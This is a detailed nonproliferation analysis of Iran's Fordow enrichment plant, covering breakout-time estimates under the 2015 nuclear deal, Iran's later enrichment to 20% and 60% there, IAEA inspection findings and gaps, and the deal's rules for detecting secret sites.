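The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* shows how the first cap determines breakout time. Making one bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 4,000 SWU, and an IR-1 does about 0.79 SWU a year. The 5,060 machines at Natanz would need 12 months. Adding Fordow's 1,044 would cut that to 10 months, so by this measure, keeping uranium out of Fordow's centrifuges added two months to the breakout time.

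*Coming Up Short*, a simplified model of Iranian breakout, also estimates that breakout would take about a year. It starts with 300 kg of 3.67% uranium and about 5,000 IR-1s, and assumes that Iran installs about 340 more each month. Iran would need seven months to build up 1,000 kg of 3.67% uranium and almost two more to enrich it to weapon grade. Rearranging the cascades for the second step brings the total closer to a year. Neither calculation depends on where the centrifuges are.

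In March 2015 US officials insisted that focusing on centrifuge numbers alone missed the point, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Signs of progress in talks on Iran* (2015). The other restrictions they mentioned, on enrichment levels and centrifuge types, also lengthened breakout time. They described Fordow as a problem still to be solved. After the deal, White House graphics reproduced in The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* showed Natanz and Fordow as two of Iran's four possible routes to a bomb.

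### Time to act

A long breakout time helps only if other governments notice the attempt and can stop it before it succeeds. Levi (2011), in *Limiting Iranian Nuclear Activities*, estimated how much time governments would need to respond. Economic pressure strong enough to change Iran's course would take at least six months. The United States could bomb Iran's plants with as little as two weeks' warning, but would prefer two or three months to gather diplomatic support and move defences into the region. Israel would want a month or two if it could not count on American help.

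According to Levi, a successful attack required enough time and knowledge of where to strike. The main targets then were Natanz and a uranium conversion plant at Esfahan, which American forces could destroy in a few nights. At Fordow, the bombs also had to reach the centrifuges. More warning would not have helped Israel's bombs reach them, which was the basis of Ehud Barak's "zone of immunity" argument.

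*Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a critique from the think tank FPRI, argued that Fordow was the only site where Iran could complete a bomb while under attack. It added that "time doesn't matter as much when the centrifuges are spinning deep underground". This is true of air strikes, but sanctions hurt Iran just as much however deep the plant is. If bombing is unlikely to work, governments need more time because they have to rely on sanctions, the slowest response, which take six months or longer.

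Breakout time can make the more dangerous of two plans look safer. Suppose Iran had enough 3.5% uranium for one bomb, with 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz and 1,044 at Fordow. It could do all the remaining enrichment at Natanz in about three months. Or it could spend about two months enriching the uranium to 20% at Natanz, then finish enriching it at Fordow in another four. The second plan takes twice as long. But if governments hesitated for ten weeks, they could still stop the first plan by bombing Natanz, while under the second the uranium would already be inside the mountain at Fordow.

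Levi similarly argued that planners should also ask how soon Iran could move the rest of the work to a secret plant that attackers could not find. A known plant that attackers cannot destroy presents much the same problem.

### How long Fordow's centrifuges would have needed

If Iran returned all 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow to uranium enrichment, including the 348 meant for stable isotopes, they would provide about 940 SWU a year. This assumes 0.9 SWU a year per centrifuge, roughly the performance that the AEI Critical Threats Project (2012) attributed to Iran's machines.

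The work required depends on the share of uranium-235 in the feed (x_f), the product (x_p) and the tails (x_t). To make 1 kg of product, a plant needs F kg of feed and leaves F − 1 kg of tails, where

F = (x_p − x_t) / (x_f − x_t)

The separative work for that kilogram is

SWU = V(x_p) + (F − 1) × V(x_t) − F × V(x_f), with V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

For example, enriching 3.5% feed to 90%, with 1% tails, takes 35.6 kg of feed per kilogram of product. The work per kilogram is 1.76 + 34.6 × 4.50 − 35.6 × 3.08, or about 48 SWU. The Wisconsin Project allows 20 kg of weapon-grade uranium for a bomb with a 16 kg core, since some is lost in processing. Producing 20 kg takes 955 SWU, about a year's work for Fordow.

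The IAEA uses a larger quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 28 kg of weapon-grade uranium. The table gives times for both quantities.

| Starting material | Uranium needed for 20 kg | Work needed for 20 kg | Time for 20 kg | Time for 28 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 4,500 kg | 4,000 SWU | 4 years 3 months | 6 years |
| 3.5% | 710 kg | 955 SWU | 1 year | 17 months |
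| 20% | 100 kg | 300 SWU | 4 months | 5 months |
| 60% | 34 kg | 96 SWU | 5 weeks | 7 weeks |

The 96 SWU figure comes from Lincy and Milhollin's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (2025), which treats Iran's 60% uranium as 54% because the IAEA reports it only as "up to" 60%. Material that was actually 60% would take about a month. The 20% row uses the formula above with a similar allowance. All rows assume 1% tails except the natural uranium row, which assumes 0.3%.

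Two other estimates give slightly shorter times. The AEI Critical Threats Project (2012) calculated that Fordow could turn near-20% uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in 95 days with the 1,064 centrifuges it held before a mid-2012 expansion, and in 47 days with the 2,140 it held afterwards. Levi thought a plant with 3,000 IR-1s would need about three months starting from reactor-grade uranium, which implies about nine months for 1,044.

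In practice, Iran would probably have needed longer than the table shows. The figures are for centrifuges that run continuously without breaking, in cascades already arranged for weapon-grade uranium. Predictions of the time needed to rearrange a plant ranged from a few weeks to six months, according to Levi. Iran could have saved feed by leaving less uranium-235 in the tails, but this takes more work. With 0.3% tails, the run from 3.5% uranium would take one and a half to two years.

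In March 2015, when negotiators were considering about 480 centrifuges for Fordow, Western officials told AP that so few machines could not enrich enough uranium for a weapon within a year. By these figures, they were right if Iran started from 3.5% enriched uranium, because enrichment would have taken about two years, but wrong if it started from 20%, when it would have taken about eight months.

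### Why the uranium mattered more than the machines

The time falls by a factor of about 40 from the first row of the table to the last, with the same centrifuges. Changing the number of centrifuges has much less effect. Removing half of Fordow's centrifuges would only double each time, so Iran could still have turned 60% uranium into a bomb's worth in ten weeks. Without any uranium to enrich, the site's 1,044 centrifuges could not produce any bomb material.

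The type of centrifuge also matters more than the number. Iran Watch estimated that a site with 1,044 of Iran's newer centrifuges, a mix of IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6 models, would produce about 4,600 SWU a year. That is five times as much as the same number of IR-1s. Starting with 60% enriched uranium, such a site could make enough material for five bombs in 45 days. A limit of 1,044 centrifuges that didn't restrict their type or feed would therefore have allowed Iran to make enough material for anything from one bomb in four years to one every nine days.

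It is also hard to make the removal of centrifuges from a plant permanent if the owner keeps them. According to FPRI, Albright told a Senate committee in December 2014 that his institute could not find any way to disable centrifuges that would take Iran more than six months to reverse. North Korea had reversed similar measures faster than expected.

Iran later broke the ban on enriching uranium at Fordow without exceeding the limit on centrifuges there. In September 2020 the head of its atomic energy organisation said that 1,044 centrifuges were enriching uranium at the plant, SpaceWar reported. The deal had allowed Iran to keep that same number.

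The ban at Fordow still depended on the nationwide caps. A bomb's worth of 20% uranium weighs only about 100 kg. If the deal had let Iran keep that much at Natanz as UF6, the ban would have delayed a breakout at Fordow by little more than the time needed to drive the uranium there and connect it to the cascades. The limits on enrichment and stockpile size meant Iran had no such material to move.

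### A breach that needs no measuring

Any uranium at Fordow beyond the recorded residue was a breach, whatever its purpose. The caps were harder to apply. The stockpile limit covered 300 kg of UF6 "or the equivalent in different chemical forms", but exempted some reactor fuel. The annex by the E3/EU+3 and Iran set up a technical working group to decide when fuel made in Iran would be difficult enough to convert back into UF6 to be exempt. It also required an agreed procedure for measuring the performance of three types of centrifuge.

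Iran could also exceed the stockpile cap through inaction, because its centrifuges at Natanz kept producing low-enriched uranium and it had to keep exporting or diluting the excess. FPRI warned before the deal that Iran could stop doing this and blame a fault in a conversion plant or a delay in transport. The stock could then grow well beyond the limit while other governments argued about the excuse. At Fordow, Iran could comply by leaving the plant alone, and it would have struggled to explain a new cylinder of UF6 there as an accident.

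But a breach that is easy to identify may still be too minor to provoke a response. FPRI thought Iran would be most vulnerable while moving equipment back into Fordow, before enrichment restarted. But it doubted that governments would go to war over equipment, even if moving it violated an agreement. Similarly, although any uranium at Fordow would violate the zero limit, governments still had to decide how much justified sanctions or war.

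### Natanz as the only enrichment site

Paragraph 72 of the annex made Natanz "the sole location for all of Iran's uranium enrichment related activities" for 15 years. This went further than a ban at Fordow, because it also ruled out enrichment plants that Iran had not yet built or disclosed.

Before the deal, the IAEA's safeguards allowed Iran to build another enrichment plant as long as it declared the plant on time, so the 2009 dispute over Fordow was about whether Iran had met that deadline. Under paragraph 72 of the deal, a second plant would have been a breach even if Iran had declared it before construction began.

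Paragraph 31 covered the construction stage by allowing Iran to install centrifuges or "enrichment-related infrastructure" only at the locations listed in the deal. In October 2009 Fordow had mounting pads and cascade piping but no centrifuges. If a similar hall had turned up after 2016, other governments could have called it a violation without finding any uranium or proving what Iran meant to do there.

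Paragraph 72 of the annex would have banned enrichment at Fordow even without a separate section on the plant. That section added a ban on storing uranium there, limits on the number and type of centrifuges, and daily access for inspectors.

The sole-site rule also confined Iran's permitted enrichment to Natanz, whose shallow underground halls other countries could bomb. This was a substantial concession for Iran, which had built Fordow to protect enrichment from attack.

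The rule provided no way to detect a secret plant, and the deal dealt separately with inspectors' access to undeclared sites. Iran had to keep its production cascades in the existing units at Natanz until January 2026, but the annex did not limit how deep a new hall there could be after that date. Since the deal, Iran has dug a tunnel complex near Natanz, and paragraph 72 does not make clear whether such tunnels would count as part of the site.

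A rule based on depth would avoid this problem. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the Trump administration offered Iran a deal under which its underground enrichment plants would become "non-operational" for an agreed period, while its above-ground plants could enrich uranium to the level needed for reactor fuel. The two governments would have had to agree on what counted as underground. Read literally, the offer would have shut the main halls at Natanz as well as Fordow. Israel attacked Iran two weeks later, before Washington and Tehran had reached an agreement.

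Although Donald Trump had withdrawn from the 2015 deal, his negotiators followed the Obama administration in treating location separately. Their offer proposed separate rules for how far Iran could enrich uranium and where it could do so.

### The five years after the Natanz cap

In the five years between the end of the Natanz cap and the end of the Fordow ban, breakout time would have shortened as Iran installed better machines. In 2016 the AP obtained Iran's confidential enrichment plan. After studying it, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by the deal's thirteenth year. A year earlier, it had estimated six months.

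Levi thought economic pressure would need six months or more to work. With only four, other governments would have had to rely more on the threat of bombing, which was credible against Natanz but much less so against Fordow. The site rule would therefore have been most useful in its last years, after the centrifuge cap had ended.

A breach would also have been more dangerous by then, because Iran would have had newer centrifuges to install in the mountain, and a thousand of them could enrich as much uranium as several thousand IR-1s. The ban was due to end in January 2031, when breakout time would have been near its shortest. None of this was tested, because the United States left the deal in 2018.

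### Was the rule worth the effort?

Critics of the site rule could reasonably say that the centrifuge caps were already enough. The White House claimed in *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* that breakout time was now at least 12 months. By the Wisconsin Project's figures, letting Fordow enrich would have shortened that by two months, and removing another 1,044 centrifuges from Natanz would have added about three.

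The IAEA also inspected Fordow and would almost certainly have detected an attempt there, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lincy and Milhollin point out that no country has ever openly diverted inspected material and raced to a weapon. The stockpile cap was another obstacle. In the model in *Coming Up Short*, Iran would need seven months of enrichment at Natanz to have enough 3.67% uranium for one bomb.

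For the first ten years, these objections are strong. Other governments would have had months to bomb Natanz before much useful material could reach Fordow, so the ban there was mainly insurance in case those governments hesitated or the caps failed. The caps failed first, in the summer of 2019, when Iran exceeded the limits on enrichment and stockpile size. It brought uranium back to Fordow a few months later.

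The lack of a precedent is less reassuring in Fordow's case. Lincy and Milhollin suggest that countries have avoided such a race partly because it would invite an attack on the sites involved, a risk that Fordow's depth reduced. *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019), by the pro-Israel Washington think tank JINSA, considers how Iran could put the most pressure on its opponents. It lists restarting enrichment at Fordow and reinstalling the centrifuges that the deal had removed among the most likely and feasible ways for Iran to shorten its breakout time.

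It is harder to judge what the United States gave up in return for the Fordow rule. In March 2015 officials told AP that the two sides were close to a limit of 6,000 centrifuges at Natanz, with perhaps 480 more at Fordow. The final deal, reached in July, allowed 5,060 at Natanz and 1,044 at Fordow. Compared with the March figures, Iran ended up with about 900 fewer working centrifuges at Natanz and over 500 more at Fordow, where they were not allowed to enrich uranium. So the United States does not seem to have accepted more enrichment at Natanz to get the Fordow rule. If there was a trade, Iran accepted less enrichment at Natanz in return for keeping more centrifuges at Fordow.

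The United States gave up a great deal on centrifuge numbers during the negotiations. It originally wanted a limit of 500 to 1,500, and a year before the AP report its officials had suggested 4,000. Iran refused throughout to dismantle its programme, so the concessions may have had little to do with Fordow. The public record does not show whether dropping the site rule would have won the United States a lower cap, longer time limits or anything else.

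## Did the conversion hold, and how was it undone?

The 15-year ban on uranium at Fordow held for almost three years and ten months, including 18 months after the United States left the deal. Iran brought uranium back in November 2019 and began enriching it four days after announcing the move. By early 2025 Fordow was making about nine-tenths of Iran's 60% enriched uranium.

### Compliance from 2016 to 2019

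On Implementation Day, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had done everything required at Fordow before sanctions relief. Six weeks later, in its first quarterly report, the IAEA found nothing to correct. The six cascades still held 1,044 centrifuges, and Iran had done no enrichment or enrichment research at the plant and had kept no nuclear material there. Iran had also given inspectors long-term visas and let them use electronic seals they could check remotely. In January 2017, Amano confirmed that Iran had removed the last of the surplus equipment on time.

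These findings are more credible because the IAEA reported small breaches elsewhere. The deal capped Iran's stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, at 130 tonnes. On 17 February 2016 inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes, and Iran shipped out 20 tonnes within a week. Since the IAEA reported an excess of less than 1%, it would probably have reported any uranium at Fordow too.

The limit on centrifuges also held. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (2019) counted 1,020 machines in the six cascades that November, another 11 in small set-ups for isotope research, and 13 in storage inside the plant. The total of 1,044 was exactly what the deal allowed. The foundation, a Washington think tank, opposed the deal and had no reason to favor Iran.

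Its analysis, however, included the complaint that Iran still had an enrichment plant at Fordow almost four years into the deal. That was true, and the deal had allowed it. Iran carried out the parts of the conversion that had deadlines, but did not finish the isotope cascades or the research centre, which had no deadlines.

### Uranium returns

After the United States announced its withdrawal on 8 May 2018, President Hassan Rouhani told Iran's atomic energy organisation to prepare to "resume enrichment at the industrial level without any limit", according to the Congressional Research Service. Iran stayed in the deal for another year, then began to abandon its commitments on 8 May 2019, in steps roughly two months apart. In July it exceeded the caps on stockpile size and enrichment level, and the fourth step involved Fordow.

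Rouhani announced on 5 November 2019 that Iran would begin feeding uranium gas into centrifuges at Fordow. The same day, Iran asked the IAEA to have inspectors at the site the next day, according to the IAEA's *November 2019 Board Report* (2019). On 6 November, the inspectors confirmed that a cylinder of natural UF6 had arrived from Natanz and that operators had connected it to the two cascades that had been spinning without uranium since Implementation Day. The two idle cascades and the two meant for isotope production were unchanged.

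According to Press TV (2019), an Iranian state broadcaster, the cylinder held 2,000 kg of UF6, and gas began to flow into the centrifuges at midnight at the start of 7 November, within two days of the announcement. Operators first used the gas for passivation, in which UF6 reacts with the inside surfaces of the machines and pipes to form a protective layer. Enrichment began on 9 November.

Iran could move this quickly because it had nothing to build. The atomic energy organisation's own account, AEOI (2019), describes final vacuum pumping, checks on the centrifuges, valves and control systems, and starting up the equipment that collects the product. The deal had let Iran keep all of this equipment and keep these two cascades running.

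The restart added little to Iran's ability to make a bomb. The two cascades had about 340 IR-1s, which could do roughly 306 SWU a year at the 0.9 SWU per machine that FDD assumes. They would have needed 13 years to make one bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium, and the cylinder held less than a third of the uranium required. FDD calculated that Iran's total enrichment capacity rose from 4,554 to 6,190 SWU a year that autumn. Fordow provided less than a fifth of the increase, and newer centrifuges at Natanz provided the rest. The added capacity and a larger stock of enriched uranium cut Iran's breakout time from 8–12 months to 6–10 months.

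On 9 November Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the clauses Iran had "abandoned" included paragraph 44, its promise to turn Fordow into an international research centre.

### Detection worked, but the incentives had gone

The IAEA told its member states about the uranium on 7 November, a day after the cylinder arrived. The report was prompt, but this was an easy test of the monitoring because Iran had invited the inspectors to watch. Iran wanted other governments to see each step because it was using the steps to press for relief from sanctions.

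Iran had accepted the limits in return for the lifting of sanctions, so it no longer had much reason to comply once the United States had reimposed its own. By bringing uranium into Fordow, Iran lost the American waiver and its Russian partner, but neither was worth much compared with oil sales. European governments could still have started the process for restoring UN sanctions, but that would probably have ended the deal they were trying to save.

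Iran argued that it was acting within the deal. Under paragraph 36 of the main text, if Iran believed another party was breaking its commitments, it could complain to the Joint Commission and then to foreign ministers. If they failed to resolve a serious breach, Iran could stop meeting its own commitments "in whole or in part". Mohammad Javad Zarif, the foreign minister, cited this paragraph when Iran moved to 20% enrichment in January 2021. He added that Iran's steps were "fully reversible" if every party complied in full, according to The Iran Primer (2021).

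The foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom had rejected the argument in January 2020. They said Iran had never triggered the dispute procedure and had no legal grounds to stop implementing the deal. They then triggered the procedure against Iran. Zarif maintained that Iran had already used it in 2018, after the American withdrawal.

Iran had a good case on the substance. The United States had reimposed sanctions it had promised to lift, and paragraph 36 covered a breach by any one of the other parties. The Europeans objected mainly on procedure, and their objection depended on whether Iran's 2018 letters of complaint counted as a formal referral. But even a perfectly conducted dispute could not have restored the deal, because the United States had left the Joint Commission and did not intend to accept its rulings.

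By January 2021, Zarif had said repeatedly that Iran would comply fully once the United States formally rejoined the deal, while President-elect Joe Biden said the United States would rejoin only after Iran complied.

### From 5% to 60%

A new Iranian law required the country's atomic energy organisation to produce at least 120 kg of 20% enriched uranium a year at Fordow, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA confined to 'piecemeal' updates from Iran, says Grossi*. That is slightly more than the feed required for one bomb. Iran cited the law when it notified the IAEA on 31 December 2020 that it would enrich to 20%, according to the IAEA's *Iran Begins Enriching Uranium to 20 Percent at Fordow* (2021).

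On 2 January inspectors found a cylinder at Fordow containing 137.2 kg of uranium enriched to 4.1%, which Iran had brought from Natanz under an IAEA seal, according to the IAEA (2021). Two days later the inspectors removed the seal, and Iran connected the cylinder and fed the uranium into six cascades, according to AFP's *Iran has started enriching uranium to 20 percent* (2021). The inspectors could remove the seal because Iran's safeguards agreement does not limit how far it can enrich uranium. The agreement requires Iran to declare the work and let inspectors account for the material.

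In IRNA's *20% Uranium Enrichment Started in Fordow Facility* (2021), Kamalvandi said the change took 12 hours and mentioned only two cascades. The IAEA's figure of six is more reliable because its inspectors were in the hall. All six retained cascades were therefore enriching uranium, including the two meant for isotopes. Iran later ran them as three linked pairs, although the deal had required it to remove the pipes that made this possible.

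Iran also installed better centrifuges at Fordow. In February 2021 it told the IAEA that it would install two cascades of IR-6s in the same wing (IAEA, 2021). That wing has room for eight cascades, so the new ones must have taken the two places that Iran had emptied under the deal. Each new cascade had 166 centrifuges. FDD's figures imply about 6 SWU a year for an IR-6 in a cascade, so the 332 IR-6s could do about twice as much enrichment work as all 1,044 IR-1s.

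Iran had been enriching uranium to 60% at Natanz since April 2021. On 20 November 2022 it told the IAEA that it would also do so at Fordow, by linking the two IR-6 cascades and feeding them uranium enriched to 5%. Inspectors found the cascades operating this way on 22 November, and the IAEA's *Iran Enriches to 60 % at Fordow* (2022) reported the change the same day.

| Enrichment level at Fordow | Iran notifies the IAEA | Enrichment under way | Cascades used |
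|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 5 November 2019 | 9 November 2019 | The two spinning IR-1 cascades |
| 20% | 31 December 2020 | 4 January 2021 | All six IR-1 cascades |
| 60% | 20 November 2022 | By 22 November 2022 | Two new IR-6 cascades |

Other governments had no more than four days' notice of any of these steps. This notice period does not include Iran's preparations, which took much longer for the IR-6s, but it shows how little warning there is once a plant is ready.

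### If Iran had stripped the whole plant

The second wing gives some idea of how much longer a restart would have taken in an empty hall. Under the deal, Iran had emptied that wing, down to the blocks on which the machines stood. Iran started refitting it for eight cascades in November 2022. Six months later, in May 2023, inspectors found the work still going on and no centrifuges in place, according to the IAEA.

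Iran was probably not working as fast as it could. It was already enriching uranium in the other wing, and in February 2023 it still had not decided whether to use IR-1s or IR-6s in the new cascades. With thousands of spare IR-1s in storage and a crew working around the clock, it might have refitted one or two cascades in a few months. But the work could also have taken a year or more, since equipping the original plant had taken just over two years.

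Stripping Fordow completely would therefore have lengthened the delay from four days to several months, perhaps a year. Inspectors would have seen pipes and centrifuges arriving long before any uranium did. If Iran had been racing to build a bomb, that warning could have been decisive. It would have mattered less in 2019, because Iran was applying pressure slowly and in public. Other governments had warning throughout the five and a half years between the return of uranium and the June 2025 attacks. A few more months would have helped only if the United States and Iran had used them to reach an agreement.

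### The findings of January 2023

In January 2023, Iran changed how the two IR-6 cascades were connected without telling the inspectors. They discovered the change on 21 January during an unannounced inspection, for which they need to give no more than two hours' notice. The IAEA said the new arrangement was "substantially different" from the one Iran had declared. Iran then told the inspectors that it had made the change on 16 January, after an unannounced inspection earlier that day.

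The new arrangement mattered because the 60% product now came from the cascade with modified pipework, which Iran could reconfigure more easily, instead of from the ordinary one.

The IAEA said Article 45 of Iran's safeguards agreement required it to declare the change in advance. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States called on Iran to meet its obligations. Iran's foreign ministry replied that it had notified the agency on 17 November about 60% enrichment and that its questionnaire covered "all the modes of enrichment", according to World Nuclear News' *Four nations call on Iran to comply with its obligations* (2023). Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said an inspector had made a mistake, according to The New Arab's *Iran slams UN nuclear watchdog chief Rafael Grossi after centrifuge report*.

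Iran's explanation is weak. On 25 January it gave the IAEA a new questionnaire that included the new arrangement, which would have been unnecessary if the old questionnaire had already covered it. Iran also could not use American non-compliance as a defence, because its duty to declare design changes came from its safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that agreement remained in force whatever happened to the 2015 deal.

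On 22 January, the day after finding the change, inspectors took samples at the point where the product leaves the cascades. Some particles contained uranium enriched to 83.7%, close to weapon grade. Iran said "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred when it began producing uranium enriched to 60% in November or when it replaced a feed cylinder. A cascade can briefly enrich uranium further than intended if little gas is leaving it. Inspectors had also found particles enriched above the declared level at Fordow in 2012.

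The Institute for Science and International Security was more suspicious. In its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2023), it worried that Iran had tested a way to make near-weapon-grade uranium undetected, or had drawn off a small amount. The institute also argued that if the enrichment level had been an accident, Iran should have reported it, as it had earlier fluctuations.

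The IAEA sampled the cylinder that had been collecting the product since November and found uranium enriched to no more than 60%. The cascades are therefore unlikely to have fed 84% uranium into that cylinder for long. The sampling could not rule out a small diversion, because any uranium Iran had drawn off would not have been in the cylinder. The agency also examined the plant's operating records. On 30 March it told Iran that the information was "not inconsistent" with an accident and that it had no more questions for the moment. It found no sign that Iran had collected uranium above 60%, but said it could confirm that no uranium was missing only after its annual check of the plant's entire stock. In late May it was still evaluating the results of that check.

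An accident remains the most likely explanation, because a plant that inspectors could enter at two hours' notice would have been a foolish place to make near-weapon-grade uranium in secret.

The change to the cascades went unnoticed for five days. The deal gave inspectors a right to daily access, so they could have returned to Fordow on 17 January, but Iran had ended that right in February 2021. After the discovery, the IAEA asked for more frequent and thorough checks at Fordow, and Iran agreed in late February.

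### Output before the attacks

Fordow soon produced more uranium enriched to 60% than the pilot plant at Natanz. Between mid-February and mid-May 2023 it produced 22.9 kg of UF6 at that level, while the pilot plant produced 16.6 kg. Fordow's output contained about 15 kg of uranium, or some 5 kg a month. Iran also dismantled the small centrifuge set-up for isotope research, which was the last of the isotope work in the plant. Inspectors confirmed in April that the set-up was gone.

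The largest increase came in December 2024, when Iran began feeding the two IR-6 cascades with uranium enriched to 20% instead of 5%, which greatly reduced the enrichment needed for each kilogram of product. The IAEA expected monthly output of 60% uranium to rise from 4.7 to 34 kg, according to *Iran Ramps Up Nuclear Program Ahead of Trump's Return* (Davenport, 2025). Davenport thought Iran was building leverage before Donald Trump returned to office.

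The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) calculated that an ideal cascade would produce about 35 kg of 60% enriched uranium a month but considered 25 kg more realistic. Actual production was 31.9 kg a month (Institute for Science and International Security, 2025). The Natanz pilot plant was making only 3.3 kg. About 34 kg is enough to make the weapon-grade material for one bomb, so Fordow had gone from producing that amount every seven months to about every month.

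The same two cascades could also have enriched 20% uranium directly to weapon grade. The institute estimated that they could make 10 to 15 kg a month, enough for a bomb in six to eight weeks. The 1,044 IR-1s that the deal left in place would have needed about four months to make enough for a bomb from the same feed, which Iran did not have at the time.

Inspectors were still monitoring Fordow closely, and a week after the IAEA reported the increase, Iran agreed to another rise in the "frequency and intensity" of inspections there, according to *Iran Accepts Tougher Oversight at Fordow Enrichment Plant, IAEA Reports* (Murphy, 2024). The agency had no power to stop the activity it reported.

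By 13 June 2025, when Israel began its attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% across all its sites, according to *Iran Increased Stockpile of Near Weapons-grade Uranium Before Israeli Attack* (Liechtenstein, 2025). If Fordow kept up its early 2025 rate until then, it had made about 200 kg since December, nearly half the total. The stock was enough for 9 to 13 bombs, depending on how much weapon-grade uranium each one needs. Fordow had about 2,700 centrifuges, according to an estimate in The Independent, almost the same number as before the deal. Hundreds of them were far more powerful than the old IR-1s.

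### What inspectors could no longer check

Iran stopped carrying out the deal's inspection measures on 23 February 2021. Inspectors kept regular access to Fordow and Natanz under the older safeguards agreement, but they lost the right to visit every day on request and access to recordings from the cameras the IAEA had installed under the deal. The cameras kept running, and the IAEA hoped to recover the recordings later. In June 2022 Iran had the IAEA remove the equipment, including 27 cameras and the device that continuously measured enrichment at the main Natanz plant.

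The effects at Fordow were fairly small. Inspectors could still count its cascades, take samples and weigh the uranium that came out. For uranium still inside the cascades, they had to rely more on Iran's estimates until the annual stock check. In November 2023 the IAEA (2023) reported that it had verified Fordow that month but had not verified centrifuge manufacturing since February 2021.

The agency lost much more of its knowledge about the rest of the programme. It no longer knew how many centrifuges or how much uranium ore concentrate Iran was producing. The IAEA said in February 2023 that even if Iran returned to the deal, inspectors could not rule out that it had made far more centrifuges than they had seen. The agency would have had to start again from a new and uncertain baseline. In May 2023 it installed cameras at workshops in Esfahan that make centrifuge parts, but these could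 not show what Iran had made in the preceding 11 months.

The loss also affected the conversion itself, because from 2021 the agency could no longer confirm that the 1,666 centrifuges Iran had removed from Fordow were still in storage at Natanz. The IAEA (2025) listed the same gap two weeks before the attacks. If Iran had moved any of these centrifuges out of storage unseen, they could be anywhere in the country.

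The IAEA had regular access to Fordow until the attacks began, when it stopped all field inspections in Iran for safety reasons (IAEA, 2025). Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* reported that by November 2025 the agency had lost its unbroken record of how much enriched uranium Iran has and where it is, which the agency calls continuity of knowledge.

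## What could the deal do about a secret site not yet found?

The deal could not directly find a secret site, but it made one much harder to supply and gave inspectors a way to get access to places they suspected. It also required Iran to report any new nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one. Iran stopped honouring these commitments in February 2021. In June 2025 it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and 17 months later inspectors still did not know exactly where it was.

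### Early notice

The 2009 dispute over Fordow was about whether the modified Code 3.1, the early-reporting rule, still bound Iran. In paragraph 65 of the annex by E3/EU+3 and Iran, Iran accepted the modified code for as long as its safeguards agreement remains in force, which settled the question for future plants.

A decision to build is hard to prove, however, because an empty tunnel looks the same before and after a government decides to put centrifuges in it. For 15 years, paragraph 31 bans installing centrifuges or related equipment at unlisted sites, even for stable isotopes. That ban is easier to enforce because pipes and mounting pads are physical evidence, but they are installed only after the digging is finished.

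Iran was not applying the modified code in June 2026. The IAEA said then that no other country with significant nuclear activities and the same kind of safeguards agreement was refusing to apply it. Iran had announced several new reactors without sending the agency early designs for any of them.

### The Additional Protocol

Ordinary safeguards focus on the plants and material a country has declared. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement, also requires the country to report related work, including uranium mining and centrifuge assembly, and lets inspectors visit more places. Inspectors can demand access with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on site, according to the Foreign Policy Association's *The Iran Deal*.

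Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 and applied it until February 2006, but never ratified it. The deal required Iran to apply it provisionally and seek ratification later. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021, and inspectors have not been able to visit any site under the protocol since. The IAEA says that until Iran applies it again, the agency cannot give "credible assurance" that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

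### Tracking uranium ore and centrifuge parts

A secret enrichment plant needs uranium, a place to convert it into UF6, and centrifuges. Arms Control Wonk (2015), a blog by arms control specialists, argued that secret plants were a greater danger than a rush to build a bomb using a known one. It said the best way to find secret plants was to check every step from the mine to the last stage of enrichment.

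This kind of monitoring had the longest time limits in the deal. For 25 years, until January 2041, the IAEA could check how much uranium ore concentrate Iran produced or bought, and confirm that all of it went to the conversion plant at Isfahan or to any future conversion plant. For 20 years, until January 2036, it could track rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible joints that connect the sections of a rotor. Inspectors could count and number every one, including those inside working centrifuges. Iran also had to declare the machines that made these parts and let the IAEA monitor them continuously.

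A secret plant would need about 4.5 tonnes of natural uranium to make enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. To finish within a year, it would need about 4,400 IR-1 centrifuges or about 670 of the newer IR-6s. Iran would have had to divert the uranium and centrifuges from supplies that inspectors were watching, or hide a mine, a conversion plant and a centrifuge workshop as well. Each additional hidden site would have given foreign intelligence services another chance to discover the programme.

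This monitoring had to start from an inventory that Iran provided, so it might have missed any rotors Iran hid before 2016. It also had to run without long interruptions. The IAEA said in September 2025 that it would never be able to reconstruct the record of rotors, bellows and ore concentrate it lost when Iran had the agency's monitoring equipment removed.

By 2025 Iran no longer needed fresh ore for a bomb, because it had enough 60% enriched uranium for several. A small secret plant could therefore finish the enrichment quickly. A single cascade of 166 IR-6s, the size Iran installed at Fordow, could enrich one bomb's worth to weapon grade in about five weeks if Iran had arranged it for the purpose. The same cascade would need four years if it started from natural uranium, so a secret plant under the deal had to be either large or slow.

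### The 24-day procedure

Paragraphs 74 to 78 of the deal set out what would happen if the IAEA became suspicious of a site that Iran had not declared. The agency had to request access in good faith, keep its requests to a minimum and avoid interfering with Iran's military activities.

| Stage | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | No limit | The IAEA tells Iran why it is concerned and asks for an explanation |
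| Negotiation | Days 1–14 | The IAEA requests access in writing; Iran can suggest another way to resolve the concern |
| Joint Commission | Days 15–21 | If the two sides have not agreed, the commission advises what Iran must do, by consensus or by five votes out of eight |
| Compliance | Days 22–24 | Iran carries out what the commission advised |

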